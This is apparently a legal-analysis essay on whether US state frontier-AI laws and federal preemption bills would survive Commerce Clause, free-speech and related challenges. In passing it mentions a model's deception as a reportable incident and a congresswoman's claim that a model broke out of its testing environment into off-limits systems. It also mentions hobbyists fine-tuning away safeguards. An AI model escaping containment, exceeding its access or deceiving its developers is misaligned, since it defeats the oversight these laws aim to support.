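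In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) doubts that, after *Ross*, the dormant Commerce Clause is still a reliable way to strike down such laws. Drawing on the train case and others, he proposes a separate rule that would bar states from regulating subjects that need a single national standard. He applies it to the RAISE Act, arguing that a developer can't train models to satisfy New York, California and other states at the same time.

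That objection does not fit the current statutes. Neither New York nor California tells a developer what data to use, what the model must refuse, or when training may begin. A single training run can comply with the New York, California and Illinois laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, found only minor, though meaningful, differences between the New York and California laws. Frazier's argument would be stronger if two states imposed incompatible requirements on the model itself.

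### Bullock's reply

Bullock considers a challenge to the leading frontier-safety laws on this ground "legally meritless." He notes that a16z's case depends on persuading a judge that the RAISE Act would not make anyone much safer. New York's legislature thought otherwise, and under *Ross*, judges should leave most policy choices of this kind to elected representatives. The Court also noted in *Pike* that it had long accepted local safety rules, and that Arizona's cantaloupe order was not one.

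Bullock's prediction seems sound for the current statutes, but a law can fail even if its stated purpose is safety. Arizona and Iowa both defended their transport laws as safety measures, and both lost after trials where the evidence did not support that claim. Those cases involved vehicles that had to cross the state, so a local rule could disrupt a whole network. Bullock accepts that some AI laws would fail, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones.

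### Can a developer tailor its product to each state?

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on adult material online. According to the Harvard Law Review blog essay, the judge did so because website publishers then had no practical way to identify New York readers, so obeying the law meant changing the site for the whole country.

Websites can now estimate where their visitors are and adjust what they show them. The essay cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court acknowledged how much the internet had changed since its earlier decisions. The essay concludes that a challenger to a state AI law should have to prove that tailoring its service to each state is infeasible or too costly, and that objecting to a patchwork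 of state laws should not be enough.

*Paxton* was a First Amendment case and did not apply the dormant Commerce Clause, so it supports only the essay's factual point. Mezzina describes a similar change in commerce cases. When CNN challenged a California law that required captions on its online videos, the state replied that CNN could detect visitors from California and show captions only to them.

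Tailoring a service by state works well for rules about deployment. If California required chatbots to show a warning before giving medical advice, a company could show it to users in Los Angeles but not in Phoenix. Some users would disguise their location, but the company would not have to redesign its service for the whole country.

Rules about a model's output are harder to comply with, but often still manageable. A company can add instructions, filters or a small amount of extra training to the version it offers in one state, which costs far less than training a second model from scratch.

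Customizing a product for each state does not work for rules about the original training run. Suppose a state bars developers from training on scientific papers about dangerous viruses. A company can't remove what the model learned from those papers whenever a resident of that state logs on. It could filter the model's answers, but it would still have broken the rule about training data. The essay's point about customization is therefore a reply to Frazier only on rules about deployment.

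Even then, if the rule applies only to models sold in the state, the developer can use location technology to block users there and sell its model everywhere else. The four justices who found no burden in *Ross* counted leaving the market as a real choice. Justice Kavanaugh thought California's market was so large that pork producers had little choice but to comply. An AI company might say the same, and an open-source developer can't leave a state's market at all.

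### SB 53 under the Pike test

SB 53 mostly avoids the training problem because it regulates what developers disclose about their safety practices and whether they keep their promises. A court would first ask whether the law is even-handed, and it is. California also bears much of the law's burden, since several of the regulated companies are important local employers and taxpayers. Justice O'Connor once explained that courts defer to state safety rules partly because the burden usually falls on local businesses, which can push back in the state's own politics. This reasoning supports California's law more than New York's or Illinois's.

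The act's geographic reach is less certain. Matt Perault points out in the a16z interview that nothing in the act's text limits it to models developed or deployed in California. Read literally, the act would require a Texas company to send summaries of its risk assessments to California even if the company trained its frontier model only for its own engineers and had no customers in the state.

A court could avoid that result by reading the act to cover only companies or models with some real connection to the state. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer in the interview, says judges often read general wording this way to avoid a constitutional problem. If a court refused to read the act narrowly, the Texas company might win an exemption, but a company serving millions of Californians would still have to comply.

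The challenger must then show a substantial burden. No published estimate of SB 53's compliance cost appears to exist, but a rough one is possible. Suppose a large developer hires 20 people at $300,000 a year each to write its framework, prepare its reports and handle incidents. That comes to $6 million a year, or 1.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for the biggest developers. The pork farmers alleged a much larger increase of 9.2 percent, though that was a share of production costs rather than revenue. The real added cost of SB 53 is probably lower than in this example because the major developers wrote safety frameworks before the act required them.

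Complying with several states' laws costs more than complying with one, but the laws need not conflict. A developer can meet all three states' incident-reporting deadlines by following the shortest one that applies, and Illinois's annual audit does not prevent it from doing anything California requires. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret. A court would then face the question about mismatched laws that *Ross* left open.

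If a judge found a substantial burden, the judge would then weigh it against the local benefits. Suppose five large developers each spend $6 million a year to comply, or $30 million in all. The expected savings in property damage alone would cover that cost if the act cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by three percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.03 points. Only benefits within the state count under the Pike test, so California would have to show that its own residents were at risk, though it could also count lives saved.

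Nobody knows how much SB 53 changes those odds. Critics can say that paperwork does not stop a determined wrongdoer. California can answer that a company has more reason to take tests and incidents seriously if it must publish the tests and report the incidents. It can also argue that the security incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026 make serious harm less speculative than it was when a16z wrote. But some of those incidents would not trigger a report under the act, which weakens California's answer.

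a16z's *The Evidence Gap* complains that judges lack the cost and benefit data they need for this test and urges the government to produce more. For now the shortage helps California. A challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, and it can't do that if neither side can measure the benefit.

Under Pike, a court can also ask whether California could protect residents equally well with less effect on interstate trade. A much lighter law that still gave the state information about dangerous models would be hard to design, because SB 53 already lets companies redact secrets and choose their own safeguards. SB 53 should therefore survive, and a court following the four-justice view might dismiss the challenge before trial.

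New York's filing rule is slightly more open to a constitutional challenge. Before the state rewrote it in March 2026, Jay warned that rules barring developers from marketing a model until they file disclosures could make them seek one state's permission to do business nationwide. He conceded that the burden might not seem very large. The final rule covers only what a developer does in New York, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe enough.

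### A law requiring approval before training

A state might instead prohibit anyone from beginning to train a model above 10^26 operations until a state agency has judged and approved the developer's safety plan. Whether the Constitution bars such a law would depend largely on which developers it covers.

A state law that covered only training inside the state would be fairly safe from a claim of extraterritorial control. A company that disliked the rule could use a data center elsewhere, so the law would place only a modest burden on interstate commerce, but it might also give residents only modest protection.

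The law would probably fail if it covered any developer with customers or employees in the state, wherever the developer trained its models. The Arnold & Porter memo describes a hypothetical in which North Dakota regulates AI development everywhere to make AI safe. A developer's few employees or customers in North Dakota would be a weak reason for the state to control a training run in Virginia. North Dakota is also in the Eighth Circuit, so a court there would have to consider the Minnesota ruling, although it could read that ruling as applying only to prices.

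A careful legislature would instead copy Proposition 12 and ban the sale in the state of any model trained without approval. Mezzina says California may ban sales within its borders of pork from pigs raised in certain ways, but he sees serious constitutional questions if the state made it illegal to raise pigs that way in Iowa whenever the meat later reached California. Both laws put similar pressure on the farmer, but under the sales ban the illegal act happens in California.

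The sales version would still have to pass the Pike test, and Frazier's point about training costs matters there. He estimates that a separate model for one state would cost one company about $1 billion, roughly three times what the pork farmers said Proposition 12 would cost their whole industry. Rather than train a second model, the developer would more likely hold back its only one until the agency decided. If that took 60 days, customers in the other 49 states would wait 60 days too. If the agency refused approval, the company would have to either give up the model or stop selling in the state. The pork farmers didn't face that risk, because any farmer who built large enough pens could sell in California.

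Washington State refused a man named Buck a permit to run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough service. In Frazier's account, the Supreme Court struck down the permit requirement in 1925 because its main purpose was to prevent competition, not to make the roads safer or preserve them. An agency that turned down an AI model because the country already had enough of them would make the same mistake, but one that refused because the developer had no plan to stop the model from helping to build a biological weapon would be pursuing a safety purpose.

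Approval could also have greater benefits than SB 53, because the agency could stop a dangerous model before it existed. A developer would reply that requiring approval only before release would protect the public just as well without interfering with research. That might be true if the danger came only from customers, but it would be less convincing if a model could escape from the company's computers during testing before release.

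Under the four-justice view from *Ross*, the developer would probably lose early, because it could comply or stop selling in the state. But the five justices who found a plausible burden in the pork case would have at least as much reason to find one here. Four of them were also willing to weigh burdens against benefits. Justice Barrett was not, because she thought judges could not compare farmers' costs with California's interest in keeping inhumane products out of its markets. She might see a physical safety law differently, since courts have long compared the costs of truck and train rules with evidence about accidents. If she did, a challenge to the approval law could go to trial, where the state would need better safety evidence than Iowa had for its ban on 65-foot trailers.

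## What have the lawsuits against state AI laws argued so far?

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has sued over AI laws in California and Colorado. In California, xAI argues that the state violated the company's rights by forcing it to publish information. Its arguments there have little to do with federal supremacy, and it does not need a federal AI statute or proof of a burden on interstate commerce to win on them.

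Musk has also gone to court over a Minnesota AI law. In April, Miller (2026), a reporter for the legal news service MLex, described the results in California and Minnesota as mixed.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 requires the developer of any generative AI system that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns or supplied the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself.

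xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its request for a preliminary injunction, xAI relied on the First Amendment, on the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation, and on the Due Process Clause, under which a law can be too vague to enforce. To get the injunction, it had to show that it would probably win the case.

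Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. The takings claim rested on trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. xAI argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that Bernal found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had pleaded it. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer that could show which secret a summary would reveal, and what that secret was worth, might have a stronger claim.

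The vagueness claim did not persuade Bernal either. xAI said it could not tell what "dataset" meant, but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. He also thought the list of topics made the meaning of "high-level summary" clear enough, at least at this stage.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. In extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasoned that the summaries help people choose between competing models. Someone with medical questions, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California really wanted to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing supposed bias in the data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute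 is meant to steer what models say.

He still concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. Evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to.

### When a state may compel a company to disclose facts

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak, so a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the standards courts use to review such laws.

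| Standard | What it covers | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. |
| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

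The most lenient test comes from Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to include that information. Lower courts later applied the test to health warnings and labels showing where meat came from. xAI argues that the test should cover only misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in 2019, but Bernal thought AB 2013 was too far from the test's original setting and applied intermediate scrutiny.

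In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made disclosure laws harder to defend. California had required crisis pregnancy centers to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but" an uncontroversial topic. Companies have since argued that other required statements are controversial too. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. It later rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

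Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 are closer to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies, but it applied strict scrutiny to this law because the reports would reveal the company's opinions on contested subjects. In the other case, the court blocked a law that required online businesses to report the risk of their services exposing children to harmful content. Those reports would go only to the state's attorney general, on request, so keeping a report out of public view does not by itself protect a disclosure law.

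States have also won. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated information that Oregon required from drug makers as commercial speech. Companies sent the information to a state agency, which published whatever was not a trade secret. The court noted that required product disclosures often count as commercial speech even when they hurt the company's business.

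### The climate ruling and xAI's appeal

California's climate disclosure laws gave the Ninth Circuit a chance to distinguish facts from judgments. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel decided which of their claims would probably succeed (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

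The panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority likened these figures to product warnings for investors. It applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which similar rules cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

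Rules on disclosing emissions from elsewhere in a company's supply chain failed strict scrutiny because they concerned other people's conduct and relied on uncertain estimates. The climate-risk reporting requirement also failed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, litigation and reputational damage, and say how climate change should shape their business. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a political subject, made within a framework the state had prescribed.

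When the panel ruled, xAI's appeal over AB 2013 was already before the same court. The company argued that its summaries are not commercial speech because they don't propose a sale, and that it has no economic reason to publish them. It compared AB 2013 to the social media law, citing AB 2013's requirements that it explain how datasets serve a system's purpose and why it cleaned them.

In a brief supporting California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) responds that the law has to require warnings because companies rarely want to publish them. It calls AB 2013 the equivalent of an ingredient label, and notes that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when arguing that its data were trade secrets.

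xAI pressed its appeal on November 18, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* AB 2013 stayed in force in the meantime. The climate ruling should help California, because later panels must normally follow a published decision and AB 2013 mostly asks a developer what it did with its own data. xAI can still win on the requirement that the law be no broader than necessary, which Bernal left open.

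### Colorado and the Justice Department

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over SB 24-205, a law against "algorithmic discrimination" that was due to take effect in June. In a passage quoted by News From The States, the company said the law imposed "onerous, nationwide requirements" that burdened its constitutional rights. It also complained that Colorado had made no findings that such discrimination was happening.

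Two weeks later, the federal government asked to join the suit. Trump had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws partly for regulating interstate commerce, but the department announced that it was relying instead on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment (Justice Department, 2026).

Suppose a bank's lending model never considers race but rejects a larger share of applicants from one racial group. SB 24-205 gave the developer and the bank duties to prevent such unintended differences. The department argued that these duties were unconstitutional. It also objected that the law permitted some discrimination while forbidding the rest, because it exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

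Colorado could answer that a bank can often fix the problem without sorting anyone by race, such as by dropping a factor that predicts repayment poorly. Federal employment law has also restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects since 1971, and the broadest version of the department's argument would threaten that rule too. But the argument has some basis, since Justice Scalia warned in a 2009 case about firefighters' promotions that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the federal rule is consistent with equal protection. The exemption for diversity programs was probably the easier target, because it treated discrimination differently depending on its purpose.

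Equal protection was also a practical choice. Without a federal AI statute, the department had no obvious preemption claim, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join important private suits over equal protection.

Colorado repealed and replaced SB 24-205 in May, before it was due to take effect. Courts usually treat a request to block a repealed law as moot, so xAI and the department would have to show that the replacement law harms them in the same way. Their equal protection argument would be hard to use against frontier-AI statutes, which do not regulate how models treat different groups.

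### Which parts of SB 53 are most exposed?

Neither of xAI's lawsuits challenges SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Transformer's July 2026 article *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* said a broad ruling against AB 2013 could endanger both acts and the Illinois law, but mentioned no direct suit against any of them. xAI has published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires. The Legal Advocates brief cites a version dated December 30, 2025, the day after xAI sued over AB 2013.

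If a developer did sue, its chances would depend on which duty it challenged. California could defend requiring the basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, because they are ordinary product information. It could also defend its penalties for companies that misdescribe their safety practices, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

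Incident reports look fairly safe as well. A company that reports the theft of its model weights and a resulting death is describing events in its own operations, as it would when reporting its emissions. Reporting a model's deception requires more judgment, because the developer must decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer might object that incident reports go to the state's emergency office, not to customers, so they are not commercial speech. California could cite *Stolfi*, where drug makers also reported to an agency, though that agency published much of what it received. The state could add that companies have long had to report workplace injuries and defective products to regulators. xAI's appeal might also help California. The company tried to distinguish *Stolfi* as a case about reports to government rather than statements to the public,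 which suggests that reports to government are easier to defend.

Safety frameworks are harder to classify. Under *X Corp.*, a state may ask for a company's existing policies, and a framework is largely a set of policies about testing, safeguards and security. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to adopt a policy on each of ten topics that the legislature chose. One topic is how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and a court might regard a policy on that as an opinion about the danger of AI.

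The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the part of the act most vulnerable to legal challenge. To write one, a developer has to use the state's definition of risk to estimate whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Ninth Circuit objected to much the same thing in the climate-risk reports, which required companies to predict an uncertain future within a state's framework. A developer could also argue that the subject is politically contested, citing the leaked draft of Trump's AI order, which dismissed catastrophic risk.

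California would answer that SB 53 covers what a company's own product can do, whereas the climate reports covered how society might respond to climate change. Testers can measure whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the summary reports what they found. The act does not make a company call its model dangerous or agree that AI needs regulation. A company that considers the risk remote can say so and explain why. Federal law has also long required some chemical plants to give regulators a predictive analysis of their worst possible accidental release.

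That answer seems strong for test results and weaker for broad conclusions about the chance of disaster. It seems weaker still for the summaries that large developers must send the state about models they use only inside the company. Those models aren't for sale, so a court would find it harder to call the summaries commercial speech. California would have to rely on its interest in knowing about a dangerous activity, as it would with a chemical plant.

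If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have little trouble showing that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but more trouble showing that no less restrictive measure would work. In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. A judge could likewise suggest that California test models itself or require particular safeguards. Either could cost developers more than publishing a summary, though mandatory safeguards would be easier to attack under the Pike test. A developer that defeated SB 53 on free speech grounds might therefore face a stricter law in its place.

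The lack of evidence about SB 53's benefits would also matter more here than under the Pike test, because the state has to justify its law under either form of heightened scrutiny, whereas uncertainty favors the state under Pike. California defended its emissions rules with studies of their effects, but in the same case it lost its argument that the rules prevent misleading advertising because the record did not support it. California has no comparable studies of safety frameworks, although incident reports and several years of published frameworks could eventually provide some evidence.

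If a court struck down one of SB 53's duties, the others could survive, because the law requires courts to keep any valid parts. Ninth Circuit precedents also do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The law firm Akerman thinks Illinois relied on disclosure and private audits to avoid constitutional challenges. A developer might still object to publishing a summary of an outside auditor's criticism of it. Illinois could respond that public companies already have to publish auditors' reports on their accounts.

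These limits would also apply if Congress passed its own version of SB 53. The First Amendment and the ban on taking property without compensation apply directly to the federal government, and courts apply much the same equal protection rules to it through the Fifth Amendment. Congress may permit states to burden interstate commerce, but it cannot permit them to violate a company's right to free speech. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the FTC set disclosure rules for the training data of high-impact models. If it became law, xAI could challenge those rules with the same free speech argument it has made against AB 2013.

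## What would change if Congress passed a law on frontier AI?

If Congress regulated frontier AI, *Raich* would be relevant because it concerns how far the commerce power reaches. A company that sells a model across the country could hardly dispute Congress's power to regulate it. A company whose model never leaves one state, or a person who adjusts a model at home, would have stronger grounds to dispute that power.

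Whether the new law also displaced SB 53 would depend mostly on the new law's wording. The proposals members of Congress wrote in 2025 and 2026 would affect the state very differently.

### A model that never leaves the state

Suppose a Texas company trains a frontier model in its own Texas data center and lets only its Texas engineers use it. Congress then requires every company with a frontier model to report dangerous incidents. The company might argue, as Monson and Raich did, that nothing it does crosses a state line.

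A company that builds a model for its own use would probably lose a challenge to such a law, for the same reason Filburn lost. A company with its own model doesn't need to buy access to someone else's, and if many companies did this, the effect on the market would be large. Justice Stevens also defined economic activity as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, which fits a company that buys huge numbers of chips to make software for its business.

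Congress could add that exempting internal models would leave a "gaping hole" in a safety law, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. For example, Representative Erin Houchin said in July 2026 that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems that should have been off limits (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

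Congress may choose not to use all of its power, though. The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and to models offered or used in that commerce. The Supreme Court has read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce," the phrase Congress normally uses to regulate as far as the Constitution allows. The Texas company could therefore argue that the act does not cover its model, even though Congress could have covered it. To win, it would have to show that the model does no work for customers or colleagues in other states, which few companies rich enough to train such a model could do.

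### Adjusting a model at home

The closest AI equivalent to Monson is a hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and fine-tunes it by training it a little further on new examples. Suppose a hobbyist in Sacramento removes a model's safeguards this way on a home computer and doesn't share the result.

Monson had a better case than the hobbyist for being left alone. Her six plants could supply only a few people, and cannabis is gone once someone uses it. The hobbyist started with a file from a worldwide market and could put the altered version online in minutes for any number of people to copy, while still having the original. It might take high prices to draw home-grown cannabis into the national market, but an altered model could spread for free. Since one copy could have national effects, the government would hardly need to add up the conduct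 of many hobbyists.

Most home fine-tuning is harmless, such as training a model to sort family recipes or write in a grandparent's dialect. But under *Raich*, courts may not exempt the harmless activities within a class that Congress has power to regulate. Justice O'Connor's objection to the majority's reasoning has some force here, because almost anything people do on their own computers replaces something they could have bought.

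Homemade machine guns are a closer comparison than cannabis. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit overturned the federal conviction of Robert Stewart, an Arizona man, for possessing machine guns he had built, reasoning that the commerce power did not reach them. After deciding *Raich*, the Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and in 2006 that court upheld the conviction. Under *Raich*, a federal ban on removing the safeguards that keep a model from helping to make biological weapons would probably survive too, if it formed part of a wider law on dangerous models. A hobbyist charged under it might have a free speech defense, but a Commerce Clause defense would be weak.

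The current proposals don't go that far. The FRONTIER Act puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which no hobbyist can do at home. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a "developer," but only in the section that displaces state laws. That definition would protect hobbyists from state rules on model development without adding federal ones.

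The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone could apparently keep using the model.

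Congress could close that gap. If it did, and California passed a law letting residents keep the model, the case would closely resemble *Raich*. The state's permission would protect residents from state penalties but not federal ones. The hobbyist would gain more than any AI company if the Supreme Court overruled *Raich*.

### When a federal ban would look like Lopez

Congress could run into trouble if it legislated too narrowly. For example, a statute might make it a crime to keep an AI model in a home with children if the model describes suicide methods, and regulate nothing else about AI. The government would have to argue that such models harm children, that the harm leads to medical costs, and that those costs affect the national economy. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of reasoning in *Lopez*. The government also could not call the ban an essential part of a larger scheme, because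 none would exist.

Congress could fix this by placing the ban in a comprehensive AI law, the drafting tactic O'Connor criticized. It could also require prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. After *Lopez*, Congress rewrote the gun law to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. Prosecutors could nearly always prove such a link for a home AI model, because either the file or the chip running it would have come from another state or country.

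### Could Congress pass a moratorium with no federal rules?

Even where Congress can regulate developers, it cannot give orders to state legislatures. That limit matters most for a moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that promote AI. Negotiators shortened the moratorium from ten years to five before the Senate removed it.

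The commerce power would support a moratorium on state AI laws, so the argument under *Murphy* would be about whether the moratorium regulates anyone other than the states.

Opponents would say that it does not, because its text is directed at states, not developers, much like the sports betting statute the Court struck down in *Murphy*. A moratorium would also confuse voters about whom to blame, which was one of the Court's concerns in that case. If an AI system injured people in California, residents might fault state lawmakers for doing nothing when Congress had stopped them from acting.

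Supporters would answer that courts look past a statute's phrasing to what it does. A moratorium would free developers from state restrictions, whereas the betting statute stopped states from lifting restrictions and so gave casinos and gamblers no new freedom. In *Murphy*, the Court read the Airline Deregulation Act as giving airlines this kind of freedom, and *Isla Petroleum* leaves Congress free to create an unregulated market if it says so clearly. Congress has also restricted state taxes on internet access since 1998 without imposing a federal tax in their place.

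Opponents can reply that the airline act was part of a federal system. Congress had controlled fares for decades before freeing them, and federal officials still police airline safety and unfair practices. In *Murphy* the Court described airlines' right as "subject only to certain (federal) constraints," and a bare moratorium would add no federal constraints. But AI developers would still have to obey general federal laws on fraud, copyright and exports, and the Court did not require new federal rules for preemption. Supporters therefore have the better argument, though no court has decided the question for a law this broad. Congress could strengthen its position by writing the moratorium as a right of developers to build and sell models free of state AI rules.

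A moratorium would be legally much weaker if it reached a state's control over its own agencies. If it stopped California from limiting how state police use AI to identify suspects, for example, Congress would be telling a state how to run its police without giving any developer a right to do anything. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by leaving states free to regulate their own purchase and use of AI.

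The last versions of the 2025 proposal instead tied the moratorium to new broadband money. A state that could realistically turn down the money would have had little basis for a claim under *Murphy*.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would impose federal duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

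The duties came largely from the state statutes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists public safety frameworks for companies with revenue above $500 million, reports on new models, and California's deadlines for reporting incidents. Those companies would also have to hire federally licensed auditors. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and twice the lost pay.

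The bar on state laws was wider than these duties because it covered the development of every AI model. A start-up building a small medical model would have faced no state rules on its development and no federal frontier duties. For that company, the draft would have worked much like a moratorium and raised the *Murphy* question again.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document in which Trahan's office named laws the draft would displace, including California's training-data law (AB 2013) and part of the state's law on watermarking AI content. The office said the three frontier-AI statutes would be "federalized," although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

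Some of SB 53 might have survived the draft. The draft would have let states regulate activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, and SB 53's transparency report is due when a company releases one. California could have argued that this exception covered the duty to publish the report. A developer would have answered that much of the report describes tests done before release. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that many state AI laws do not clearly separate development from deployment, so courts would have had to make this distinction repeatedly.

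Critics objected that the draft took too much authority from the states. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling." According to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, Anthropic argued that courts should resolve any ambiguity about preemption in the states' favor.

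Jung also describes two Senate proposals. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would preempt state laws that conflict with it. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal AI center develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this bill would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because voluntary advice leaves states a lot of room to regulate.

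### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer is large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
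- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also retain a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The bill defines safeguards as "good enough" if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Under SB 53, each company decides how much risk to accept.

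In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. This bar would not expire. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting children, and most rules on how people and businesses use AI. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because most of what it requires developers to disclose is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

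The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill says that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. The summary would not settle a dispute, because courts apply the text that Congress enacts, and the text is less clear. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new," because they existed before the federal act. A developer would point out that the clause forbids states to "enforce" laws as well as adopt them, which makes most sense if it covers laws already in force. The developer has the better reading, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the word "new."

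The incident-reporting part of the clause also covers more than the sponsors suggest. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the bar as limited to catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses. Yet the text covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," whether or not they are catastrophic. If a state required chatbot developers to report cases in which their product encouraged an adult to commit suicide, a developer could argue that the federal act forbids that rule. The state would reply that it is regulating how the company offers its chatbot to the public, which the bill lets states do in some circumstances.

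The bill would also give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but it doesn't set a delayed start date for its ban on state laws. If the ban took effect immediately, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules months before the federal ones began.

The Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, which is a serious weakness if training keeps getting more efficient. Only Congress could extend the federal duties to models below the compute threshold, which, according to Jared Kaplan, already include most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. A state that tried to regulate those models would face the argument that the bill preempts its law. Its best response would be that the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from frontier models, and so does not preempt rules on the dangers of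 smaller ones.

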